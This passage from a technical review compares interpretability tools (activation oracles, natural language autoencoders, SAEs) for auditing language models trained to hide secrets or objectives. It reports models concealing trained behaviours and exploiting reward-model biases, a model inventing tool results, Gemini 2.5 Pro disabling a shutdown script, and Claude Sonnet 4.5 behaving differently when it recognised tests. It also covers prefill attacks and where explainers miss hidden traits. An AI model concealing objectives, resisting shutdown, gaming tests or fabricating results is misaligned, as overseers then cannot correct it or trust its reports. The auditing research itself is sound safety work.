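| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Which word an oracle tended to miss depended on its training. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and the "moon" oracle "moon". All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse any request for the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

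A linear probe on the oracle's late activations could still identify the word, but the oracle's output layer ranked it low. Removing the oracle's fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than removing them anywhere else. So the oracle represented the concept but had learned not to put it into words.

Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact mechanism. A plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in nearly all the training activations but almost never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, the oracle would be most likely to miss a trait that is always active in the target model, such as a hidden objective, which is what an auditor most wants to find.

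The experiment covers one base model and five words, so it is not known how common such blind spots are. The result is still a good reason to read a fine-tuned model with an explainer trained on the original. The NLAs that recovered "moon", "ship" and "snow" were all trained only on the original models. The result also means that an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent, unless the same oracle can find it when someone injects it.

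### How natural language autoencoders confabulate

NLAs avoid one of the problems above because they aren't given a question that could contain a cue. But their explanations often include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these details usually fit the theme of the text. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several adjacent tokens.

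Reading explanations for themes and repeated claims is sensible, but the repeated claims are not fully independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer explains all of them, so it may repeat its mistakes.

If the reconstructor can detect false claims, removing a true claim from an explanation should make the reconstruction worse, and removing a false one should not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports a test of this by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. Both trends were so noisy that the NLA team calls the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

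The order of the effects makes sense if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the truth, rather than to whether it is true. Naming the wrong king still indicates the right dynasty, which helps the reconstruction. This would also explain why confabulation did not become rarer with more training. The test covered only claims about the input text. Auditors care more about claims about what the model was planning or why it did something, but these are harder to label as true or false.

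Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims directly during the last 50 of 550 training steps. Claude Opus 4.8 judged accuracy by comparing each explanation with the preceding text and with sampled continuations. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate and left most other abilities intact, although the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. When the team had applied the same kind of reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly because they became vaguer. For example, an explanation that had named a university's Korean club instead described an "academic event" with "language or cultural participation".

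The judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA trained this way may therefore become reliable about the text without becoming more reliable about the model. The criticism above suggests treating the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. After such training, that bound would be even less informative about the claims an auditor can't check.

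### Identifying an activation without describing it

A good reconstruction score may not support every claim in an explanation. Take the explanation "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half identifies a region of activation space, which may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. The second half describes what the state does. If deleting it leaves the reconstruction equally good, the score doesn't support it. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two versions because they predict different behaviour.

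*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this idea on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into a vector, which was scored by its cosine similarity to the actual activation. The right explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with a single claim changed only 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 47 to 73 percent. In one of these versions, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright".

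The geometry explains why such a change hardly matters. The rebuilt vector is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \cos 1.6^\circ,$$

which gives 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for false one-claim versions was also 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

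The 60 percent figure has two limitations. First, the experiment treats the NLA's own explanation as true. Such explanations often contain false details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, where no method could do better than chance. Second, the test does not measure how well a person would do with the explanation. Someone who reads "trademark" will choose it over "copyright", whether or not it is right. The result does show that this reader can't use the reconstruction score to check whether the word is correct.

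Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result by changing claims one at a time and measuring the drop in reconstruction quality,

$$\Delta = r(\text{explanation}) - r(\text{explanation with one claim changed}),$$

where $r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect copy. The explanations of an NLA for the same model scored 0.84, but only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims made a difference of more than 0.05. The method has low sensitivity, so this is a lower bound. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depends on the gist of an explanation.

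Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic. This points to another cause of confabulation. The activation at that token may not contain many of the details, and the verbalizer fills them in because its training data always included some. Better verifiers can expose these details, but training the verbalizer more can't recover information that the activation doesn't contain.

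### What the explanations still get right

NLA explanations can still be informative. A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate, so accuracy has to be checked with tests whose answers are known independently.

The Taboo test above is one such check. The verbalizer was not trained on these fine-tuned models, yet it named the right secret word far more often than the wrong ones. By the standards of the argument, though, naming "moon" only identifies something about the moon in the activation. A claim that the model is concealing the word would need a separate test.

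In the evaluations by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B inferred attributes such as a writer's native language better from explanations than from the full text, which text inversion alone can't explain. The team had also removed documents that stated or directly implied these attributes. But the verbalizer may have made the inferences itself. Its warm start used summaries by a stronger model, which could have trained it to infer and state such attributes. To rule this out, one could train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of summary from the text, then compare its summaries with the verbalizer's explanations.

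Another evaluation tests what explanations reveal about the target model's behaviour. Qwen3-8B sees 30 questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked, and gets the last one wrong. In half of the 876 cases it would have answered correctly without the mark, and in the other half it would have made the same mistake anyway. A judge reads the explanation of the activation at the final mark and has to decide which group the case belongs to. The text looks alike in both groups, so an explanation that only recovers the text should not help the judge much.

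Scores on this task rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the changes to the NLA recipe helped. The judge also saw 48 labelled explanations of other cases, so the explanations only had to differ in some way that correlates with the hint's influence, and did not have to state that influence. The scores are some evidence that the explanations carry information about what the model would have done, but weak evidence that a person could learn it by reading them.

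In the fabrication tests, a required tool was broken and the model invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of activations at the invented result included phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1 percent of explanations for transcripts without fabrication. Here too, the earlier text shows that the tool failed, so an explainer could infer that the result was invented. A good control would use activations from a case where the tool failed but the model had the true value from elsewhere.

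NLA explanations seem to contain true information that can't be verified from the reconstruction score. The evidence is good for concepts present in the activation, moderate for facts about the text that the target model can't report, and weak for claims about why the model acts as it does.

### Training the target model to be readable

If the information isn't in the activation in a readable form, one could change the target model instead of the explainer. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the target model during training and penalises the model when they can't read certain chosen facts from one of its layers:

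$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}} .$$

The correct answers for the predictors come from the text, not the model. This matters because a more obvious approach, training the model to bring each activation closer to its NLA reconstruction, destroyed information, since the model can meet that objective by discarding whatever the NLA fails to reconstruct.

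Dingeto first used small models trained on stories and marketplace listings with blanks filled from a known list, so the true content of every activation was known. In every run, ordinary NLAs developed private codes, which were false words that the reconstructor relied on. Dingeto detected these codes by training a separate reconstructor, which made much less use of the false words. With RECAP the codes disappeared, and newly trained NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. The model's language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

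The larger released NLA shows less sign of such codes. When a model outside the pair reworded its explanations, the typical loss was about 2 percent of the loss from swapping in another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words produced a loss of 15 percent on the same scale, so the pair depends somewhat on word order.

RECAP only partly worked on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. With 64 chosen words, newly trained probes detected whether each word was present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. But a new verbalizer stated the content correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time, though it almost never did so without RECAP.

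The probes were more useful as a check on the verbalizer. In one test, an adversary edited explanations to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score, and removed about 87 percent of the penalty for lying. A probe on the RECAP model still separated lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, while the same kind of probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, no better than guessing.

Dingeto's method requires someone to choose the facts in advance and to know the right answers during training. That is feasible when the fact is whether a word appears in the text, but much harder when it is an intention. Applying the method to an existing model also requires training it further, so the investigator is then explaining a changed model.

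### A checklist and an example

The following checks apply to oracles and NLAs, except where only an oracle has a question to vary:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims, and mark which ones the transcript can confirm.
2. Ask the same question without activations, and note how often the same answer appears.
3. Give the question and the text to a model without activations.
4. Swap in activations from the same text in another context or another fine-tune.
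5. Rephrase the question, and include versions that suggest a different answer.
6. Sample several times and at several tokens. For yes-or-no questions, compare the logits with those for cases whose answer is known.
7. If the explainer does not mention something, inject that concept and see whether it can report it.
8. Derive a prediction about the target model's behaviour from each remaining claim, and test it by ablation or steering.

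Suppose an oracle reads the "smile" model and answers, "The model is thinking of the word 'smile' and is hiding it to keep the user playing." The answer contains three claims, about the word, the hiding and the motive.

To check the word, the investigator first asks the oracle for it without supplying activations and records how often it answers "smile", since the oracle might produce such a common noun anyway. Next, they give the hints to another language model. If that model can work out the word, activations from the hints are no use for this test, so the investigator uses activations from the tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model has written any hints. They then run the same prompt through the "dance" model. If the oracle now answers "dance", the difference must come from the activations. Finally, they ablate latent 9936 in the "smile" model and check whether its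 hints stop pointing to smiling.

To test the claim about hiding, the investigator needs a different comparison model, one that plays the same game but is free to say the word. The "dance" model is also hiding a word, so the oracle should give the same answer for both, and agreement would not be evidence for the claim. The investigator should also ask "What is the model thinking about?" instead of "What is the secret word?", because the latter reveals that there is a secret.

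The remaining claim is that the model hides the word "to keep the user playing". The investigator could test this motive only by specifying something the model would do differently if it were hiding the word for another reason, such as following the rules of the game. Until someone finds such a difference, the findings should not include this motive.

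## The same audits with different tools

The best evidence on which tool to use comes from studies that gave several tools the same target model and the same question. Most of these studies are auditing games, a format that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers train a model to have a trait that it won't reveal in ordinary conversation, and an investigator who doesn't know the trait tries to find it. The Taboo models are a small version of this kind of game.

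### What SAEs contributed to the original game

The model in the original game has learned to write whatever it expects a reward model to score highly. A reward model is the network that grades a language model's replies during training. Researchers first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictional Oxford research paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and others are harmful, such as scoring replies lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

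An investigator who notices chocolate in odd recipes has found only a symptom. To win, they have to discover that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them.

Bricken and colleagues later gave this task to automated agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them.

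This makes the SAE's contribution hard to judge. The agent may have used the latents mainly as an indirect way to find the incriminating documents in the training data. Anyone able to train such an SAE already has that data and could search it directly. An SAE may also lack a latent for an idea that appears rarely in its training text, or that the target model pieced together from many documents.

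### One agent with an NLA or an SAE

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by training an NLA and an SAE on general text only, at the same layer. Their target was a version of the reward-seeking model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original paper. The agent could prompt the target, and in different runs they gave it different combinations of the NLA, the SAE and a search tool for the target's training data. At the end of each run, the agent had to write a report naming the root cause and as many of the resulting behaviours as possible.

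Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report counted as a win if it showed that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not done reliably | No reliable improvement |
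| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents that could search only the pretraining text won more often than agents that could search all the data. The agents with all the data assumed that the misbehaviour came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, while those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once.

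The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so the agent learned little from it beyond what the target's replies already showed. In a typical success with the NLA, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations that described this as an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA helped the agent connect individual biases but did not significantly increase the number it found.

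The NLA had an advantage over the SAE, even though both used the same layer and training text. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. It could have recalled the Oxford study from those weights, as the Qwen3 oracle did with censored facts.

One result suggests this is not the full explanation. The explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. If those NLAs also started from the target's weights, they had access to the same facts, so the difference must depend on what the activations contain. A better test would be to run the successful NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

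The dependence on the layer is also a practical problem, because an investigator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team chose a layer just before the middle because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, and this helped both the NLA and the SAE.

The grading may have helped the NLA somewhat. The team started from the grader that Bricken and colleagues had used and added a clause to credit evidence from the target's internals, which they thought the old version undervalued. They then adjusted the rubric until the grader's results agreed with their own grades on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, but it rewards the kind of evidence that an NLA supplies, and the same team built the NLA. The benchmark also has only one target model, so it shows that an NLA can reveal a root cause without access to the training data, but gives little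 evidence of how often this would happen with other models.

### AuditBench: 56 models instead of one

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on a much larger set of targets. The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Covering every combination of behaviour and training methods took 56 models.

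The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the target's text, not its activations. One of them gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. This made no difference when the agent wrote the prompts itself, but the success rate rose to 58.0 percent when another language model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Two other black-box methods reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent with similar help.

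Tools that use activations did worse. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. The two strongest tools in this group were activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prompts that elicit confessions, but each beat chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours.

How much the tools helped depended on how the target model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five activation-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference, and on models with the stronger training they often made the agent do worse. Real models might resemble any of these groups, so it is hard to predict from an average over all 56 models how well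 a tool would work on a particular one.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced accurate hints in separate tests often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or saw the right evidence but didn't turn it into a hypothesis. The SAE's output could easily have been hard to sort through, because it included up to 50 latents per token for responses to 50 general prompts, even after a filter had removed the tokens whose latents shared no theme. A poor result in the benchmark could therefore be due to how the tool presented its evidence. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also have made better use of that evidence.

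The direct comparison between the SAE and the oracle is also weaker because the SAE read layer 50 and the oracle read layer 40. Bias towards a favourite tool seems less of a concern here, because the black-box tools performed better even though Marks, who helped supervise the work on activation oracles, is also an author of *AuditBench*.

### Secret-keeping models

Auditing games like these test the agent as much as the tool. Cywiński and colleagues reduced the agent's role by asking a narrow question about each model and allowing only a few guesses.

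Besides the Taboo models, they built two other kinds of secret-keeping model. The user-gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer health or lifestyle questions as if they knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but deny knowing when asked. The hidden-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction such as "reply in Polish" in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. It follows the instruction but never reveals it.

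A smaller language model had to guess the secret from each tool's evidence. For the word and the gender, the team used Gemma 3 4B and allowed one guess. For the instruction, the team chose Llama 3.1 8B because it can't decode Base64 itself, and allowed five guesses.

An SAE produces far too many active latents to hand over to a guesser, so the team ranked them with a formula borrowed from text search:

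$$\text{score} = \bar{f} \cdot \log\frac{1}{d}$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the latent's average strength on the chosen tokens, and $d$ is the share of all tokens on which it is active. Suppose a latent for punctuation has an average strength of 5 and is active on half of all tokens, while a latent for smiling has an average strength of 1 and is active on one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, their scores are 3.5 and 6.9, so the smiling latent ranks first despite being weaker.

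Methods that don't use activations did best in all three settings. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead, because it learned to keep the secret only as the assistant. The SAE and the logit lens also helped the guesser consistently, but less.

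Karvonen and colleagues later ran their activation oracle on the same models, using prompts that ask for the secret directly. The target model refuses, and the oracle has to identify the secret from the target's activations. The oracle beat the best earlier activation-based method on all three tasks. For the Taboo word, it was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the logit lens. For the hidden instruction, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the logit lens. For the user's gender, it was right 97 percent of the time, more often than the SAE. But it matched or exceeded the best black-box method on only two of the three tasks.

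The comparison favours the oracle in one respect, because the earlier tools had to pass their evidence to a small guesser, while the oracle for the Taboo and gender models is a 9B model that answers directly. Some of the earlier tools' errors may have been the guesser's. But the earlier tools had an advantage too, since Cywiński and colleagues had optimised them by hand for each task. Karvonen and colleagues wrote only two questions per task for the oracle and kept whichever did better on separate validation prompts. They also had GPT-4.1 shorten the oracle's answers about the hidden instruction to fit the scoring format.

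Small choices, such as which activations the oracle received, had a large effect on these scores. One version of the oracle, trained only on questions about system prompts, found 4.4 percent of the Taboo words from the activations of the whole prompt and 21.6 percent from only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. That difference is as large as the one between the main oracle and the logit lens.

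### Searching a database instead of training an explainer

SAEs and oracles both learn from large collections of activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether they find anything that an agent couldn't find by searching such a collection directly. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. Given a new activation $a$, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini looks up the most similar stored activations, reads the accompanying texts and guesses what they have in common. It averages the activations that fit this guess into a direction $u$ of length one, and removes that direction from $a$:

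$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$$

The agent then searches again with $a'$. If $a = (4, 3)$ and the first concept has the direction $(1, 0)$, the remainder is $a' = (0, 3)$, so the next search finds texts that match the second coordinate. The agent is not given the text that produced the activation, and the method requires no training.

They compared this agent with Google's SAE for Gemma 2 9B and with the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released:

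| Task | Retrieval agent | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word of 20 Taboo models | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |

The abstract claims that the agent outperforms both tools at eliciting secrets, but the oracle did better on the secret-word task. For this task, the agent made only one search and named the main theme of the texts it found. With the "smile" model, for example, the agent would succeed if the most similar activations came from passages about smiling.

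Balasubramanian and Feizi's result shows that finding a Taboo model's secret word hardly requires a trained explainer, so the task is a weak argument for training one. They also take the result as direct evidence that the oracle's success on the task is largely due to retrieval. That goes too far, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

The setup also gave the agent some advantages. On another test, which asked for the main concepts in summaries of US legislation, the agent did poorly until the researchers added legal documents to its database. The option to add documents is a benefit of the method, but the SAE and the oracle received no comparable help. The SAE's 72 percent on gender is also better than an investigator could expect in practice. It depends on discarding every latent whose label does not mention gender, which only someone who already suspected the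 answer would do. Without this filter, the SAE did no better than guessing.

The oracle scored 80 percent here and 21 percent in Karvonen and colleagues' study of Taboo models, but the two studies tested it differently. Balasubramanian and Feizi also accepted closely related guesses, such as "fire" for "flame". They used prompts that ask for a hint rather than the word itself, and they took the activation from the start of the assistant's turn, which suits this task better. They also reported the better of two results, one from the fine-tuned model's activations and one from those activations minus the original model's. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same tool on the same kind of model.

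### Reading the difference between two models

Subtracting the original model's activations is useful in its own right. If an investigator has both models, they can run the same text through each and compute

$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}} .$$

Much of what both models represent about the text cancels out in $\Delta$, so an explainer that receives it gets less information about the text and relatively more about what fine-tuning changed.

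Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models they had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Half the training data was ordinary chat. They compared the oracle with the activation difference lens (ADL), a method by Minder and colleagues that patches the difference into a prompt and also steers the model with it. ADL needs about 100 trial outputs to find a suitable steering strength. The oracle received a single fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", along with the differences for the first ten tokens of an unrelated prompt.

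A GPT-5 agent read the output of one tool and proposed what the model had learned. GPT-5 mini graded the proposal from 1 to 5, using the rubric that Minder and colleagues wrote for ADL. The proposals averaged about 2 with either tool, slightly better than those of an agent that could only talk to the models.

A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but did not detect anything wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this was close to the maximum, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject. The test could therefore do little to distinguish between the tools. The comparison was at least fair, since Minder and Dumas, who had developed ADL, ran it as co-authors of the paper on oracles.

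A later comparison had more room. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used the same rubric on three existing models based on Qwen2.5-7B, with five gradings for each tool:

| Subject of the bad advice | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Agent with chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
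| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent that had only chat could ask the models five questions, while the agents with the other tools couldn't ask any. All three tools therefore revealed something that a short conversation did not. The ranking of the three tools is less certain, because there were only three targets and the oracle did best on finance but worst on medicine. The comparison did not include an SAE.

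The result is more credible because the researchers came from outside the groups that invented these tools, although they had to train a new oracle for this model themselves. The NLA, by contrast, had not been trained to interpret differences. Its explanations usually began by describing the genre, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent took these phrases for the main finding because they appeared in nearly every explanation, while the subject of the advice appeared in only some. Sheshadri and colleagues observed the same kind of failure, in which the agent received useful evidence but left it out of its hypothesis.

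NLAs can also be trained for this purpose. The researchers continued the reinforcement learning on differences between Taboo models and their originals, with a bonus for naming the secret word:

$$r = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha m ,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 otherwise. On seven Taboo models that they had kept out of training, explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B version then named the right word 35.8 percent of the time, up from 9.2 percent. The words of other Taboo models mostly stayed below 2 percent, so the NLA had not simply learned to list common nouns. With Gemma 3 12B, the improvement was only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

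The difference often revealed the secret word at tokens before the user's message. Activations there can't depend on anything the user writes, so an investigator doesn't need to find a prompt that provokes the behaviour. However, the method needs the original model, and the fine-tuning must be narrow enough for its effects to stand out. Outside auditing games, a model's developer usually has earlier versions of the model, but the changes between versions are much broader.

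### Scores and caveats

| Task | Tools compared | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause in a reward-seeking model | NLA, SAE, search of training data | NLA succeeds without training data; SAE gives no reliable gain | One target; the NLA's makers adapted the grader; the NLA started from the target's weights |
| 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models | 13 configurations, including SAE and oracle | Chat alone 35.5%, best black-box tool 58.0%; oracle among the best activation-based tools, SAE of little use | A small agent had to make sense of the output |
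| Secret word, exact | Oracle, logit lens, SAE, black-box methods | Oracle 21%, best earlier activation-based method 4% | Earlier methods relied on a 4B guesser |
| Hidden instruction | The same | Oracle 59%, best earlier activation-based method 52% | GPT-4.1 shortened the oracle's answers |
| Secret word, exact or related | Retrieval agent, oracle, SAE | 73%, 80%, 51% | The agent's makers ran the comparison; related guesses count |
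| Subject of harmful fine-tuning | ADL, oracle, NLA, chat | 3.55, 3.18, 2.67 and 1.80 out of 5 | Three targets; needs the original model; no SAE |

Trained explainers beat the SAE in every study that included both, apart from individual behaviours in *AuditBench*. This agreement is more convincing than any single score because the studies used different agents, targets and graders. However, every task involved finding a hidden trait that can be described in a few words, which suits explainers because they are trained to produce words. The SAEs had also learned from general text, so they may have lacked a latent for what the fine-tuning added.

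The case for using activations at all is weaker. On the secret-keeping models and in *AuditBench*, black-box methods did as well as or better than the activation-based tools. Black-box methods work because the trait affects what the model writes when given the right prompt. They would be less useful for explaining how the model arrived at a single reply it has already given.

### The rigged calculator

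Auditors can also use an NLA to find a possible explanation and then test it with another tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in the case where a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem and the model reported the correct answer, 491. The model didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the instructions, the user couldn't see the tool's output.

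The transcript fits several explanations. The model might have worked out the answer before using the tool, or checked the result and silently corrected it. It might also have planned to mislead the user about what the tool returned.

The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out an answer in advance and later looked back at that answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

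The attribution graph, which had "ends with 91" latents on the original problem, showed that the final answer drew on the tool's output but more strongly on the model's earlier result. This supports the claim about where 491 came from without relying on the verbalizer.

The graph does not test the claim about deception, which rests on the NLA's explanations at earlier tokens not mentioning deception. An explanation can leave out something that the activation contains. Suppressing the "ends with 91" latents on the original problem would test the claim about the calculation more strictly. If the model relied on an answer it had worked out in advance, it should then report 492 more often.

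## The dispute over what interpretability should aim at

The audit of the rigged calculator produced a plausible account of one answer but did not fully explain how the model does arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether that matters. Some want to work out a network's whole computation. Others would use any method that helps with a concrete safety problem, or would train explainer models to interpret the network.

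### Three aims

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once, whereas a programmer who adds print statements learns a little from each run and can easily be misled. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will still work on those systems.

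Progress towards this aim means simpler and more rigorously tested circuits. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, with no account of the MLPs. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models they train from scratch to be sparse. Even in these models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

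Anthropic's mechanistic work has a similar aim. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah says it studies features, the weights that connect them, and the circuits they form. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the work on superposition as a foundation for this. Gao counts Anthropic's attribution graphs as part of the ambitious programme, but notes that they give up some rigour to work on large models.

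Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this aim. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem on a current model, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes.

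The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, without using its activations, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

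The PCD's developers agree with parts of both positions. They think pragmatic work has the right kind of target but gives too little weight to how far networks build complex computations from simpler ones. Ambitious work accounts for this structure, but they suspect it may be impossible to complete. They would instead train an AI assistant on a task such as predicting the effects of interventions, and design it so that people can extract what it learns. On this view, sparse latents are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they resolve superposition. The bottleneck could also contain logical formulas, which would show how concepts combine.

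### Whether only measured outcomes show progress

The pragmatic argument has three premises:

1. Researchers easily convince themselves that they are making progress when they are not.
2. Nobody knows how to convert an internal score, such as reconstruction error, into a statement about what a tool can do.
3. Success on a well-chosen task does give a reason to think that the real goal is closer.

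It follows that researchers should judge methods by such tasks. Google DeepMind supports the second premise with its own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction, but learned little from this about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned far more from the negative results on probing.

Its main example of a good task comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

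The usual objection to the pragmatic approach is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, considers this a risk throughout the framework. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so would do well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that work on the metric eventually crowds out work on understanding.

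The Sonnet experiment shows how this could happen. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead to blackmail. Anyone who measured only such mentions would have counted all these vectors as equally successful. DeepMind also points out that the vector that did change the model's behaviour might contain concepts related to misalignment, and so might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but the 8 percent figure alone can't rule it out.

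DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can test the claim that a single direction controls refusal by removing that direction and checking whether the model then complies with harmful requests. The team also advises researchers to look regularly for ways in which success on a proxy might not mean progress toward the goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens. This is a good answer as long as someone notices the problem, which in the lie detector's case requires some idea of what deception looks like inside the model.

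Gao also wants measurable progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with the values that written explanations predict, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed circuit implies that the swap should make no difference. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Since those scores can't show which method is better, he also has to rely on weaker tests for now.

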